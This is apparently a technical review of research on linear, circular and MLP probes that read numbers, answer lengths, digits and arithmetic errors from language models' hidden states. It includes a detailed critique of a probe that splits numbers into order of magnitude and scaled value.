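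The same probe's output had a correlation of 0.393 with the number of characters that must change to turn one number into the other. By that measure 100 and 200 are close, because only one digit differs. A perfect probe would still show some of this correlation, since numbers of similar size often share their first digits. But Marjieh and colleagues also saw patterns in the readings that matched the digit strings and not the values, so a probe for size can also pick up how a number is written.

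### Output the model has yet to produce

In the addition study, Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states at the last token of the question to predict the number the model would write under greedy decoding, whether or not it was the correct sum. This task is close to reading a forecast, and these probes also had a high R².

However, the probe could have done some of the addition itself. Both numbers in a question have the same length, and their values remain readable at later tokens, though less accurately at the last one. For two numbers of similar size, the average of their base-2 logarithms plus one is close to the base-2 logarithm of their sum. The probe computes a weighted sum, so it can apply this rule even if the model has not added the numbers. The rule gives 6,429 for 2936 and 3519, whose sum is 6,455. It is less accurate when the numbers are further apart, giving 5,294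 for 5678 and 1234, whose sum is 6,912.

Zhu and colleagues therefore changed the hidden states to see whether the answer followed. In Mistral-7B, they added a small vector along the probe's direction at six consecutive layers while the model was writing its answer. The model wrote a larger number in 73% of 1,000 questions when they changed layers 14 to 19, far more often than when they used the hidden state's own direction. However, any larger number counted as a success, and the changes could be crude, as when the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515. When the researchers tried to move the probe's reading to a specific new value, the model kept writing its original answer, so the direction influences the size of the answer but doesn't determine it.

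They also replaced the hidden states at individual digits in the question and found that the probe could read a value the model didn't use. At the 6 in 5678, a probe can read the value of the digits so far, 56. The researchers replaced the hidden state at the 6 with one from a run on 9999, where the value so far is 99. If the model used that value, the answer should have changed as though the number began with 99. Instead, the answer changed from 6912 to 7212, as though only the 6 had become a 9.

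Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict another numerical property of a model's output, the length of its answer in tokens, from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and joined the hidden states from all layers into one input. The probes predicted the token count itself rather than its logarithm. On five datasets of ordinary questions, the average absolute error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of always guessing the dataset's median length.

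The most detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Prediction of answer length | Average absolute error, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Always the median length | 58.7 |
| Ridge regression on the prompt's length and words | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the hidden states | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other answers to the same prompt | 34.8 |

The model sampled its answers at random, so their length varied even for the same prompt. This limits how accurately length can be predicted from the prompt alone, and the last row gives an estimate of that limit. The probe covered 69% of the distance from the constant guess to the limit. But the second row shows that the prompt's surface features alone are enough to get about half of the probe's improvement. A weighted sum can combine many weak clues into a useful estimate, so Merzouk and colleagues go too far when they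 argue that a linear probe can't compute its target from such clues.

The probe was trained to minimise squared error, with the length of one sampled answer as the label for each prompt. Because the mean minimises expected squared error, such a probe learns to approximate the mean length for each kind of prompt. A probe for a model's mean forecast therefore doesn't strictly need 100 samples per prompt, and can learn from single samples if there are enough prompts, though each label is then much noisier.

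Merzouk and colleagues trained another probe to read the remaining length at every token of the answer. On GSM8K its average error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for counting down by one per token from the estimate made at the end of the prompt. Across all models and datasets, the probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 cases. The model's hidden states evidently gain information about the length as the answer develops.

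Adding this probe's direction to the hidden states at layer 24 also changed how much the model wrote. The average answer length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the strength and sign of the addition, compared with 227 without it. The experiment didn't include random directions of the same size, so it doesn't show how much of the effect is specific to the probe's direction.

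## Probes for the digits of an answer about to be written

A linear probe for a number's size gives only a rough value. Another option is to read the digits one at a time, since each has only ten possible values. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Yucheng Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and Mrinmaya Sachan tried this on sums that a model was about to answer. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B IT, a small open model that Google trained to follow instructions. It has 26 layers and, like Llama 2, splits every number into single digits.

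### The first digit of a sum

Each prompt contained two worked examples and then asked for the sum of two three-digit numbers that total less than 1,000. The model had to repeat the question in its answer, as in 652+185=837. Sun and colleagues saved the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote the sum, and trained probes to predict the sum's first digit, which is 8 in this example. The hundreds digits add up to only 7, so the model can't reliably get the first digit right without working out whether the tens carry.

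The researchers tested Gemma on nearly every possible pair of numbers, and it got only 3,329 of the 319,972 sums wrong. To get roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they picked 800 examples, 100 for each first digit the model wrote, from 2 to 9. (No correct answer starts with 0 or 1, because the smallest possible sum is 200.) They used 560 examples for training and 240 for testing, and trained separate probes for each layer.

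They compared four kinds of probe. In the table, h is the hidden state, which has 2,304 entries in this model.

| Probe | Predicted digit | Approximate number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | w·h + b, rounded to the nearest whole number | 2,300 |
| Logistic | the digit i with the largest wᵢ·h | 23,000 |
| Circular | 10θ/2π, where θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h) | 4,600 |
| MLP | the digit i with the largest entry in W₂ᵀ ReLU(W₁ᵀh + b₁) + b₂ | 1.2 million |

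The linear probe is a ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 that treats the digit as a quantity. The logistic probe treats the digits as ten categories, each with its own weights. The circular probe computes two weighted sums, uses them as the coordinates of a point, and converts the point's angle around the origin (computed with atan2) into a digit. The MLP probe has 512 units with ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero.

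The linear probe had low accuracy at every layer. The other three improved with depth and levelled off at about 92% in the last four or five layers. The circular probe did as well as the MLP probe with less than 1% as many weights.

The probe's 92% accuracy on the first digit is not evidence that the model plans ahead, because that digit is the next token, and the model selects it by comparing weighted sums of its final hidden state. If the model always wrote the most probable digit, a logistic probe with the right weights would be correct nearly every time at the last layer. The 8% of errors probably come from the small training set and the unusually difficult arithmetic problems in it. The experiment is more informative about when the digit becomes readable and how the model encodes it.

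### Digits on a circle

Sun and colleagues plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which they vary most and coloured each point by the first digit of the correct sum. Points for different digits overlapped at layer 15 but formed separate clusters arranged in a ring at layer 25.

Other researchers had already found such rings for numbers in the prompt. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the whole numbers up to 2,000 and trained one circular probe for each digit position. Each probe learned to map the hidden state to the point

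(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

where t is the digit. On numbers that weren't in the training set, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over the layers from the third onwards. When the researchers put all 2,000 values on a single circle, accuracy fell below 1%. Most bases other than ten gave at most 20%. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, so its digit-by-digit code doesn't simply come from the way its tokeniser splits numbers.

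Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses these circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the part of the hidden state that encodes one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Doing this to the 7 should turn it into a 2, making the answer 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar intervention based on a linear probe succeeded less than 1% of the time. However, they magnified the flipped part 19 times, in case the model held the number in several forms at once. The circles clearly affect the answer, but the model may also encode the number in other ways.

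Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles for the answer as well. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100, and described the hidden state for a number a as a weighted combination of nine terms:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term is a straight line and the others are positions on four circles. Together they form a kind of helix. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, and the one with T = 2 shows whether the number is even. At the last token before the answer, the same nine terms computed for a + b described GPT-J's hidden states well. Inserting this approximation into a run on a different sum raised the score of the original sum's answer. The evidence was weaker for Llama 3.1, which may use other methods too.

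Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because a line would have to be extremely precise. They fitted a line to GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. When they added numbers by adding their positions on this line, fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, too large for rounding to correct.

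*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports that OLMo 2 32B shows little of this wave-like structure in its number embeddings, although the model gets only 0.05% of simple additions wrong.

### Why a straight line misreads a circle

The following example is an illustration and not a result from any of these studies. Suppose the hidden state contains nothing except the digit's position on a circle, with digit d at the angle θ = 2πd/10. Each digit is then 36 degrees from the next, and 9 is next to 0. The best linear probe for the digit's value, assuming that all ten digits are equally common, is

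ŷ = 4.5 − cos θ − 3.08 sin θ

It gives these readings:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3.50 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.88 | 3.50 | 5.50 | 7.12 | 7.74 | 7.12 | 5.50 |

The readings explain about 63% of the variance in the digits. But when they are rounded to whole digits, only one is correct, the 4 if halves round up or the 5 if they round down. A weighted sum projects the circle onto a line, so digits on opposite sides of the circle can get the same reading, as 1 and 3 do here. The probe does little more than separate low digits from high ones.

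A logistic probe identifies every digit on the same circle correctly. If the weights for digit i are (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ), each digit's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the true digit, which is 1 for the true digit and at most 0.81 for any other. This probe also uses only weighted sums, but it compares ten of them instead of rounding one.

The circle probably explains only part of the linear probe's failure in Gemma. The answers in that experiment start with the digits 2 to 9, which leaves a gap in the circle. If these eight digits lay on a clean circle, the best linear probe would explain 89% of the variance and get four of them right, an accuracy of 50%. Real hidden states are noisier, and 560 examples are few for fitting 2,304 weights. Rounding to the correct digit also requires a close fit. If the errors are normally distributed, a linear probe would need an R² of about 0.98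 to match the other probes' 92% accuracy.

### The correct digit when the model writes a wrong one

Sun and colleagues next trained the same kinds of probe to predict the first digit of the correct sum, whatever the model went on to write. The model's first digit is wrong in about half of the examples, so a probe that could only read that digit would be right about half the time. The logistic, circular and MLP probes exceeded 90% accuracy in the deeper layers. The researchers take this as a sign that hidden states often contain the correct result even when the model writes another one.

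The result may have a less striking explanation because of how the examples were chosen. All but one of Gemma's 3,329 errors had a wrong hundreds digit. About 66% also had a wrong tens digit, but only 16% had a wrong ones digit. Writing 607 for a sum of 597 would produce this pattern, so many of the errors probably involve sums near a multiple of 100, where two first digits are almost equally plausible. The study of number embeddings mentioned above found something similar in two other small models, which tended to give the token they wrote a lower probability when the answer was wrong.

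Errors make up about 1% of all the sums but roughly half of the dataset, so a wrong answer was about 95 times as likely to enter the dataset as a right one. Suppose Gemma is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of sum where its two most probable digits are nearly tied. About 91% of these sums in the dataset would be errors. A probe could then do well by choosing the second most probable digit whenever the top two are nearly tied, even if the model has no separate record of the correct answer. Sun and colleagues do not report testing the probes on a random sample of sums or comparing them with the model's own second choice. Either test would help to separate the two explanations.

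### Reading the operands early and the sum late

The probe might also find the correct digit by adding the two numbers itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes to read the digits of the two operands (the numbers being added) from the hidden states at layer 5:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 95.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% |
| Second number | 98.3% | 99.6% | 100% |

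If these errors are independent, both hundreds digits are readable about 93% of the time and all six digits about 78% of the time. A probe that could add should therefore predict the first digit of the sum fairly well at layer 5, but the probes for the sum became accurate only much deeper in the network. Sun and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that the probe isn't doing the addition.

Other work places the calculation at similar depths. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J mostly assembles the sum in layers 14 to 18 of 28, and that later layers turn it into an output. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of four small language models, also locates most of the arithmetic in the higher layers.

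The operand test is good evidence that these probes can't do the whole sum from what layer 5 contains. It is weaker evidence against a probe that finishes a partly completed sum. If the digits lie on circles, adding them means adding angles, which requires products of coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

An MLP probe may be unable to learn this from 560 examples. In a later layer, however, the model might already have added the hundreds digits and left only the carry undecided, so the probe would need far less calculation of its own. Sun and colleagues settle on a similar middle position: the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result. (Their test also applies less directly to time series, where a simple average of recent values can already be a good forecast.)

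### Detecting errors

If one probe can predict the digit the model will write and another can predict the correct digit, a disagreement between them suggests an error. Sun and colleagues built three detectors this way, from pairs of circular, logistic and MLP probes. A fourth detector is a single MLP that predicts directly whether the model's first digit will be right. The fifth uses two circular probes trained together and applies a sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, to the difference between their angles. Equal angles give 0.5, so the output doesn't measure agreement, and the two angles need not represent the written digit and the correct one.

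Most of the detectors were more than 90% accurate in the later layers, and the best reached 95.4%. The number of worked examples in the prompt made little difference. Accuracy was 94.6% with none and 95.8% with one.

These figures come from a dataset in which about half of the answers are wrong, but errors would be much rarer in normal use. Suppose a detector classifies 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers correctly, and the model gets 1.04% of its sums wrong. In 10,000 sums, the detector would flag about 99 errors and 495 correct answers, so only one flag in six would point to a real mistake, far fewer than 95% accuracy might suggest. The detector could still be useful if answers are easy to check.

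The detector may have an advantage over asking the model to check its own work. In the four models studied in *The Validation Gap*, the layers that check an arithmetic solution come before those that fully encode the result. A probe on a late layer can therefore use information that wasn't yet available to the model's check.

### From plain sums to written reasoning

Sun and colleagues also tested the probes on word problems from GSM8K. They kept the problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with new three-digit values, and asked Gemma to write each step as an equation. This gave 685 steps, about half of them correct. When trained on these steps, the logistic and MLP probes predicted the digit Gemma was about to write with about 92% accuracy, and the circular probes with about 85%. Accuracy for the digit of the correct answer was slightly lower, at 80–90%.

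The error detectors trained on plain sums also worked here without further training, with about 85% accuracy. However, the two settings are very similar at the point that matters, since in both the model has just written two numbers joined by a plus sign, followed by an equals sign.

Performance fell when Gemma could write its reasoning freely, with the best detector reaching 72% accuracy. The logistic probe still predicted the model's upcoming digit correctly 87% of the time, compared with 66% for the circular probe. The linear probe was right only 3% of the time, which is worse than guessing, probably because its outputs had drifted outside the range of possible digits. The researchers had trained all these probes on plain sums of three- to five-digit numbers.

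Results for numbers in the prompt also suggest that such transfer has limits. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports that, for Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did not carry over well to ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked in both settings. Training on more varied text might therefore help the digit probes too.

Sun and colleagues then used a detector to correct errors. It flagged 200 of the 685 steps, and of these 200, 178 were wrong and 22 were right. If half of all the steps were wrong, it missed nearly half of the errors. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and had the model calculate the sum again. The two most successful messages corrected 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%). A message stating that the step was definitely wrong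 corrected 16, and one asking for a detailed recalculation corrected 11.

The model kept all 22 correct steps correct after every message except the one that called the step definitely wrong, after which it got one wrong. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and in normal use most flagged steps could be correct. The low correction rate suggests that the model usually repeats its mistake when it redoes a calculation. Once a detector has flagged a step, a calculator would fix it more reliably.

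### Later digits and other models

The study also covers subtraction, sums of numbers up to 99,999 and a second model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The probes worked about as well in each case. The Phi-3 results probably don't show what happens when a single token contains several digits. Sun and colleagues present Phi-3 as a model with a different tokeniser, but according to Altıntaş and colleagues it also splits numbers into single digits.

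Sun and colleagues concentrated on the first digit of the answer because nearly all of Gemma's errors occurred there, and they trained no probes for the second or third. Kantamneni and Tegmark found whole answers in the hidden states before the model wrote them, but in their models each answer was a single token. Neither study shows whether a model that writes one digit at a time already holds the later digits when it is about to write the first. A probe for the first digit gives 8 for both 837 and 81,204, so reading a complete number also requires its order of magnitude.

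## Splitting a number into order of magnitude and scaled value

Piskorz and colleagues read a complete number by predicting it in two parts. For 873, one network predicts the order of magnitude, 2, and a second predicts the scaled value, 8.73. Together they give 8.73 × 10² = 873. They chose this design because the numbers in their study range from thousandths to thousands, and a probe with a single numerical output tends to learn the large numbers and fit the small ones poorly.

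### Why a single output struggles

Suppose a probe's predictions for 5,000 and 0.5 are both 10% too high. The errors are 500 and 0.05, so the squared errors are 250,000 and 0.0025, and the first example adds 100 million times as much to the total as the second. As scaled values, both numbers are 5 and both predictions are 5.5, so each squared error is 0.25.

The imbalance affects training through the gradient, the quantity that determines how far and in which direction each weight moves. For a linear probe, one example contributes

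2(ŷ − y)hⱼ

to the gradient of the weight for entry hⱼ of the hidden state. If the hidden states are about equally large, the example at 5,000 pulls on the weights 10,000 times as hard as the example at 0.5. Piskorz and colleagues train with Adam, an algorithm that divides each weight's steps by the typical size of its recent gradients. This keeps the steps at a sensible size overall, but it doesn't restore the balance between large and small numbers in the same batch of examples.

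Real probes can't fit every example perfectly, and training them with squared error sacrifices accuracy on the small numbers. *Neural Regression For Scale-Varying Targets* (Khakhar and Buckman, 2022) gives the example of predicting the half-lives of isotopes, which range from about 10⁻²⁴ to 10³⁰ seconds. A model could predict zero for all the short-lived isotopes and barely increase its squared error.

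Normalising the targets, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, is common but doesn't help here, because it divides every error by the same number. If the standard deviation is 2,500, the errors of 500 and 0.05 become 0.2 and 0.00002, and their squares still differ by a factor of 100 million.

Khakhar and Buckman tested this on tasks where one network had to predict either a small or a large quantity. In one task, the network read an Amazon review and predicted either its star rating or its length in characters, depending on a marker in the input. Networks trained on squared error (with or without normalised targets) or absolute error did not reliably learn both quantities, but networks that predicted the number's digits one after another did. Khakhar and Buckman attribute the improvement to treating the digits as categories rather than to predicting them in sequence.

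The simplest way to turn a number into a category is to divide the range into equal bins, but covering −10,000 to 10,000 in steps of 0.001 takes 20 million bins. An output layer with 512 inputs would then need about 10 billion weights, more than Llama-2-7B has. Predicting digits in sequence avoids this, but it brings back the step-by-step generation that a probe is meant to replace.

Loh, Shang and Poupart (2025), in *Basis Transformers for Multi-Task Tabular Regression*, predict all the binary digits of a number at once. Their model learns from many tables whose targets have very different ranges. It has one output for the sign and one for each power of two, and the loss weights every binary digit equally. However, similar numbers can have very different binary digits. For example, 511 is 0111111111 and 512 is 1000000000, so if the model gives both equal probability, its prediction for each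 of the ten digits is uncertain. Splitting a number at powers of ten causes a similar problem, but at far fewer values.

### What a logarithm fixes

An older and simpler remedy, which the linear probes for size already use, is to train on the logarithm of the target. *The When and How of Target Variable Transformations* (2025) describes this as a widely used way to make a skewed target more balanced and as a way to even out its variance. If a probe predicts z = log₁₀ ŷ, a prediction ŷ that is 10% too high makes z too high by log₁₀ 1.1 = 0.041, so the squared error is 0.0017 whether the true value is 5,000 or 0.5.

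Piskorz and colleagues reject both ordinary squared error and log-scaling, writing that both fail to provide stable gradients, "prioritising optimisation of the largest values only". This is true of squared error on the raw numbers but not on their logarithms, where the gradient with respect to z depends only on the ratio between prediction and target.

The statement would be true if the probe predicted a logarithm and the researchers converted it back to an ordinary number before calculating the error. The loss would then be (10ᶻ − y)², and its gradient with respect to z would be

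2(10ᶻ − y) · 10ᶻ · ln 10

The extra factor of 10ᶻ makes the imbalance worse. If both predictions are 10% too high, the gradient for 5,000 is 100 million times the gradient for 0.5, compared with 10,000 times for a probe that predicts the number directly. Piskorz and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

Accuracy can also depend on whether a model is trained on the logarithm of a positive target or has an exponential function built into it. *An Exponential Factorization Machine with Percentage Error Minimization to Retail Sales Forecasting* (2020) compares the two approaches, and the exponential version was more accurate on all but one of the datasets. The study suggests that the logarithm works better when most targets are small and a few are very large.

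Yuchi and colleagues' linear probes predicted logarithms closely on artificial questions, which is another reason not to reject log-scaling altogether. Their success shows that the logarithm can be a workable target for a probe, though not that a large MLP would train smoothly on the same targets, because the probes used ridge regression, which needs no gradual training.

One drawback of log-scaling for this task is that it doesn't minimise the squared error of the number itself. Suppose a hidden state is equally compatible with labels of 100 and 900. Predicting the average, 500, minimises the expected squared error, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to the geometric mean, √(100 · 900) = 300. Predicting 300 instead of 500 raises the expected squared error from 160,000 to 200,000. *Predicting Pediatric Surgical Durations* (2016) describes a similar mismatch. The study used squared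 error on logarithms because the hospital's measure of success allowed for a percentage error, but it notes that this choice is "by no means optimal" for the original measure, which treated overestimates and underestimates differently.

The other drawback is that zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. *AI-Assisted Identification of Magnetic Orders and Skyrmions* (2026), which predicts the magnetisation of materials, uses log(1 + y). This works at zero, and none of the study's targets were negative. The study also gave larger targets extra weight during training, which suggests that the logarithm did not already favour them.

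The logarithm of 1 + |y|, with the sign of y restored afterwards, can handle targets of either sign, but it is almost linear near zero. It turns 0.5 into 0.405 and 0.05 into 0.049, so the larger number is still about eight times the smaller one. It would therefore do little to equalise relative errors for series between −1 and 1. The plain logarithm has the opposite problem near zero, because it places 0.001 and 0.002 as far apart as 500 and 1,000.

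### The order classifier and the value regressor

Both parts of the magnitude-factorised probe take the final comma's hidden states from layers 25 to 32 as input. These total 32,768 numbers, which Piskorz and colleagues don't rescale. They also trained probes on individual layers from 16 to 32, but combining several layers worked better than using any single one.

The first part, the order classifier, has one hidden layer of 512 units with GELU activation, a smooth variant of ReLU, and one output for each possible order of magnitude. The lowest order is −3 and the highest is log₁₀ D, where D is the limit on the size of the numbers in a dataset. This gives four classes for D = 1 and eight for D = 10,000. The researchers removed all windows with labels of D or more, so the highest class should never be correct.

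Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L_order = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of examples in a batch and pᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct order for example i. A probability of 0.90 for the correct order gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.91. The loss depends only on the correct order's probability. If the label is 870 and the classifier gives order 2 a probability of 0.90, the loss is the same whether the other 0.10 goes to order 3 or to order −3.

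The second part is the value regressor, which has its own 512 units and a single numerical output. It takes the hidden states and the scale 10ᵏ for an order k as input. The probe runs it once for each order, and each run gives a scaled value rₖ and a complete prediction rₖ · 10ᵏ. The scaled value includes the sign, so −873 has a scaled value of −8.73.

The classifier and the regressor have about 17 million weights each. Piskorz and colleagues train the classifier first, then keep its weights fixed while they train the regressor, which they found worked better than training both together. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that the regressor's loss depends on the order of magnitude that the classifier predicts, which would often be wrong early in joint training.

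The regressor's loss, as the paper gives it, is

L_val = (1/N) · Σ (r_m̂ − y/10^m(y))²

where m̂ is the most probable order according to the classifier and m(y) is the correct order. For a label of 5,000 or 0.5, the target is 5, which removes the huge imbalance between orders.

Some imbalance remains within each order of magnitude. A prediction that is 10% too high gives a squared error of 0.01 for 1,000, whose scaled value is 1, but 0.81 for 9,000, whose scaled value is 9. The squared error for a given percentage error can therefore vary by a factor of up to 100, compared with 100 million in the earlier example. Log-scaling removes this variation.

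Across the full range of orders, the scale input 10ᵏ varies from 0.001 to 10,000, a spread the probe is designed to avoid in its targets. Large scales can outweigh the hidden states, while small ones have little effect. Giving the regressor the exponent k instead would have avoided this.

For D = 1, a rough calculation suggests that the regressor can hardly respond to the scale. The training settings allow about 9,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than the learning rate at each step, so no weight is likely to move by more than about 0.09. If the weights start at typical small random values, changing the scale from 0.1 to 0.01 shifts the output by less than 1, even if all 512 units change it in the same direction. But representing 0.095 at these two scales requires outputs of 0.95 and 9.5.

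### Combining the two parts into one prediction

The simplest rule would be to take the most probable order and ignore the rest. Piskorz and colleagues instead take the three most probable orders, multiply each one's prediction by its probability, and add up the results:

ŷ = Σ pₖ · rₖ · 10ᵏ

Suppose the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08 to orders 1, 2 and 3. The regressor predicts a scaled value of 8.7 at order 2, so using only the most probable order gives 870. The weighted sum also depends on the regressor's predictions at orders 1 and 3. The table shows three possibilities, with the complete prediction after each scaled value.

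| What the regressor predicts | Order 1 (0.02) | Order 2 (0.90) | Order 3 (0.08) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same scaled value every time | 8.7, or 87 | 8.7, or 870 | 8.7, or 8,700 | 1,481 |
| The same number at a different scale | 87, or 870 | 8.7, or 870 | 0.87, or 870 | 870 |
| The average number of that order | 9.7, or 97 | 8.7, or 870 | 1.1, or 1,100 | 873 |

In the first row, order 3 adds 0.08 · 8,700 = 696 to the prediction, almost as much as the 783 from order 2. Probability misplaced on a higher order raises the prediction far more than the same probability misplaced on a lower order reduces it. If order 4 were among the top three with a probability of only 0.01, it would add 870 and roughly double the prediction. The cross-entropy loss doesn't prevent this, because it penalises misplaced probability equally at every wrong order.

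In the second row, the regressor adjusts its output so that the complete prediction is always 870. The classifier then affects the result only through any probability it gives to orders outside the top three.

The third row is the statistically sound version. A number of order 3 is at least 1,000, so a regressor whose estimate is near 870 should predict just above 1,000 for that order. A number of order 1 is below 100, so the regressor should predict just below 100 for that order. The average of a quantity is the sum of its averages in each category, weighted by the categories' probabilities. The weighted sum is therefore the best prediction under squared error if the classifier's probabilities are accurate and the regressor predicts the average for each order.

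### Which behaviour the training loss rewards

The three versions differ only when the order is wrong, so it matters how the regressor is trained on wrong orders. Suppose the label is 870 and the classifier wrongly picks order 3. The regressor then receives a scale of 1,000, but its target is still 870 divided by 10², or 8.7. The loss is lowest when it predicts 8.7, which stands for 8,700 at that scale. Whenever the loss is computed at a wrong order, it therefore trains the regressor towards the behaviour in the first row of the table.

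This contradicts the paper's description of the method. Piskorz and colleagues say that the regressor predicts the target scaled by the *predicted* order, and that it receives the scale so that it can adjust to each order. The target in the example would then be 870/10³ = 0.87, which matches the second row. But if the classifier picked order −3 for a label of 870, the target would be 870,000, and this one example could dominate the training.

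A similar model avoids both problems. In *An Empirical Investigation of Contextualized Number Prediction*, Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2020) hid a number in a sentence and trained models to predict it from the rest of the text. Their best model also has a classifier that predicts the exponent and a regressor that predicts the scaled value for a given exponent. During training, the regressor receives the correct exponent, and the researchers use the same exponent to scale the target. The regressor therefore learns about order 3 only from numbers of order 3, which produces the third row of the table.

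The two training methods are identical for most examples. Piskorz and colleagues report that the classifier picks the correct order more than 90% of the time, and the regressor then receives the correct scale. The loss therefore rewards the first row's behaviour on fewer than one example in ten. On the rest, it does not directly constrain the regressor's outputs at the other orders, which depend on how the regressor generalises from similar examples.

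### Numbers near a power of ten

The difference between the training methods matters most near a power of ten. The numbers 990 and 1,010 differ by only 2%, but 990 has order 2 and a scaled value of 9.90, while 1,010 has order 3 and a scaled value of 1.01. A plain MLP that can't distinguish between them can predict about 1,000, but a factorised probe has to combine two very different pairs of order and scaled value.

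Suppose the label for a certain kind of hidden state is 990 in 48% of cases and 1,010 in 52%, and the classifier has learned these probabilities. A regressor trained at the correct order learns 9.90 for order 2 and 1.01 for order 3. The weighted sum is

0.48 · 990 + 0.52 · 1,010 = 1,000.4

which is an excellent prediction.

Under the loss that Piskorz and colleagues give, the regressor always receives a scale of 1,000 for these hidden states, because order 3 is slightly more probable. Its target is 9.90 in 48% of cases and 1.01 in the rest, so it learns their average, about 5.28. At order 3, this average represents 5,280, which is far from either label. If the regressor also predicts 5.28 at order 2, the weighted sum is about 3,000, or three times the right answer.

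Errors this large should be easy to notice in the results if they were common. Either the probe is rarely this uncertain about the order of magnitude, or the training differed from the formula in the paper. Comparing the probe's errors for numbers just below, just above and far from a power of ten would help show which explanation is right, but Piskorz and colleagues don't report this comparison.

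### Numbers near zero

Zero has no order of magnitude, because log₁₀ 0 is undefined. Nonzero numbers between −0.001 and 0.001 have orders below −3, for which the classifier has no class. The bins for the median answer start at 0.001, which should exclude windows with smaller medians, but a window's mean or greedy output can still be smaller than that, and the greedy output can be exactly zero. The paper gives no rule for such labels.

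The sign causes another problem. The numbers 0.0095 and −0.0095 are almost the same for most purposes, but their scaled values are 9.5 and −9.5. Predicting one when the label is the other adds 19² = 361 to the regressor's loss. Predicting 0.8 for a label of 0.9 adds only 1, although the actual error is about five times as large. Training therefore puts heavy weight on the signs of tiny numbers, even though they hardly affect the MSE of the final predictions. This matters for the series in the study because many of them are waves that cross zero repeatedly.

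### Probability outside the top three

The probabilities of the three most probable orders don't always sum to 1, and the paper's formula doesn't correct for this. Suppose they are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.12, and the regressor's complete prediction is 870 for each order. The weighted sum is 0.92 · 870 ≈ 800, which is 8% too low. The missing probability always makes the weighted sum closer to zero than it should be. Dividing the sum by the total probability, here 0.92, would fix this.

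The effect is probably small in practice. With D = 1, only three of the four classes can be correct for labels of 0.001 or more, so a well-trained classifier should put nearly all the probability on those three. The datasets with larger numbers have more classes, so probability can more easily end up outside the top three. Even then, a classifier that is confident about the order loses very little.

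### How much the factorised design helps

Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared their exponent model with one that predicts the logarithm directly and is trained to minimise the absolute error. Both models used BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and they trained BERT's weights as well as the output parts. They measured how often each model predicted the correct order of magnitude and its average error on the log₁₀ scale, where an error of 0.3 means being off by about a factor of two.

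| Text | Correct order, log model | Correct order, exponent model | Log error, log model | Log error, exponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 64.9% | 74.6% | 0.567 | 0.500 |
| Dollar amounts in financial news | 43.6% | 56.9% | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| Scientific papers | 78.2% | 81.0% | 0.374 | 0.385 |

The exponent model was clearly better on financial news. On scientific papers, it predicted the order of magnitude correctly more often but had a slightly larger average error. Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick suggest that classifying the exponent helps because a missing number can have several plausible sizes. In a news article, it might be a percentage or an amount in millions, and their log model can favour only one region of the number line. All the numbers in these experiments were at least 1, so neither model was tested on negative numbers or values near zero.

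Several years later, *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) still called the method the state of the art for this task. The study also found a single unit in the model that predicted fairly well whether a missing number had order 3. However, that model had learned to classify exponents during training, so the finding doesn't show that ordinary language models have such units.

Piskorz and colleagues compared their probe with two plain MLP probes, one with log-scaling. All three used the hidden states of Llama-2-7B on the dataset for D = 1. The table shows the MSE of the predictions.

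| Target | Magnitude-factorised probe | Plain MLP | Plain MLP with log-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.0150 | 0.0255 | 0.0400 |
| Mean | 0.0061 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |
| Median | 0.0058 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |

The factorised probe's MSE was 41% lower than that of the better plain MLP for the greedy output, 33% lower for the mean and 42% lower for the median. The square root of the MSE gives a typical error in the units of the series. For the mean, this was 0.078 for the factorised probe and about 0.095 for the plain MLPs, on numbers between −1 and 1, which is a useful improvement but a smaller one than the 33% drop in MSE suggests.

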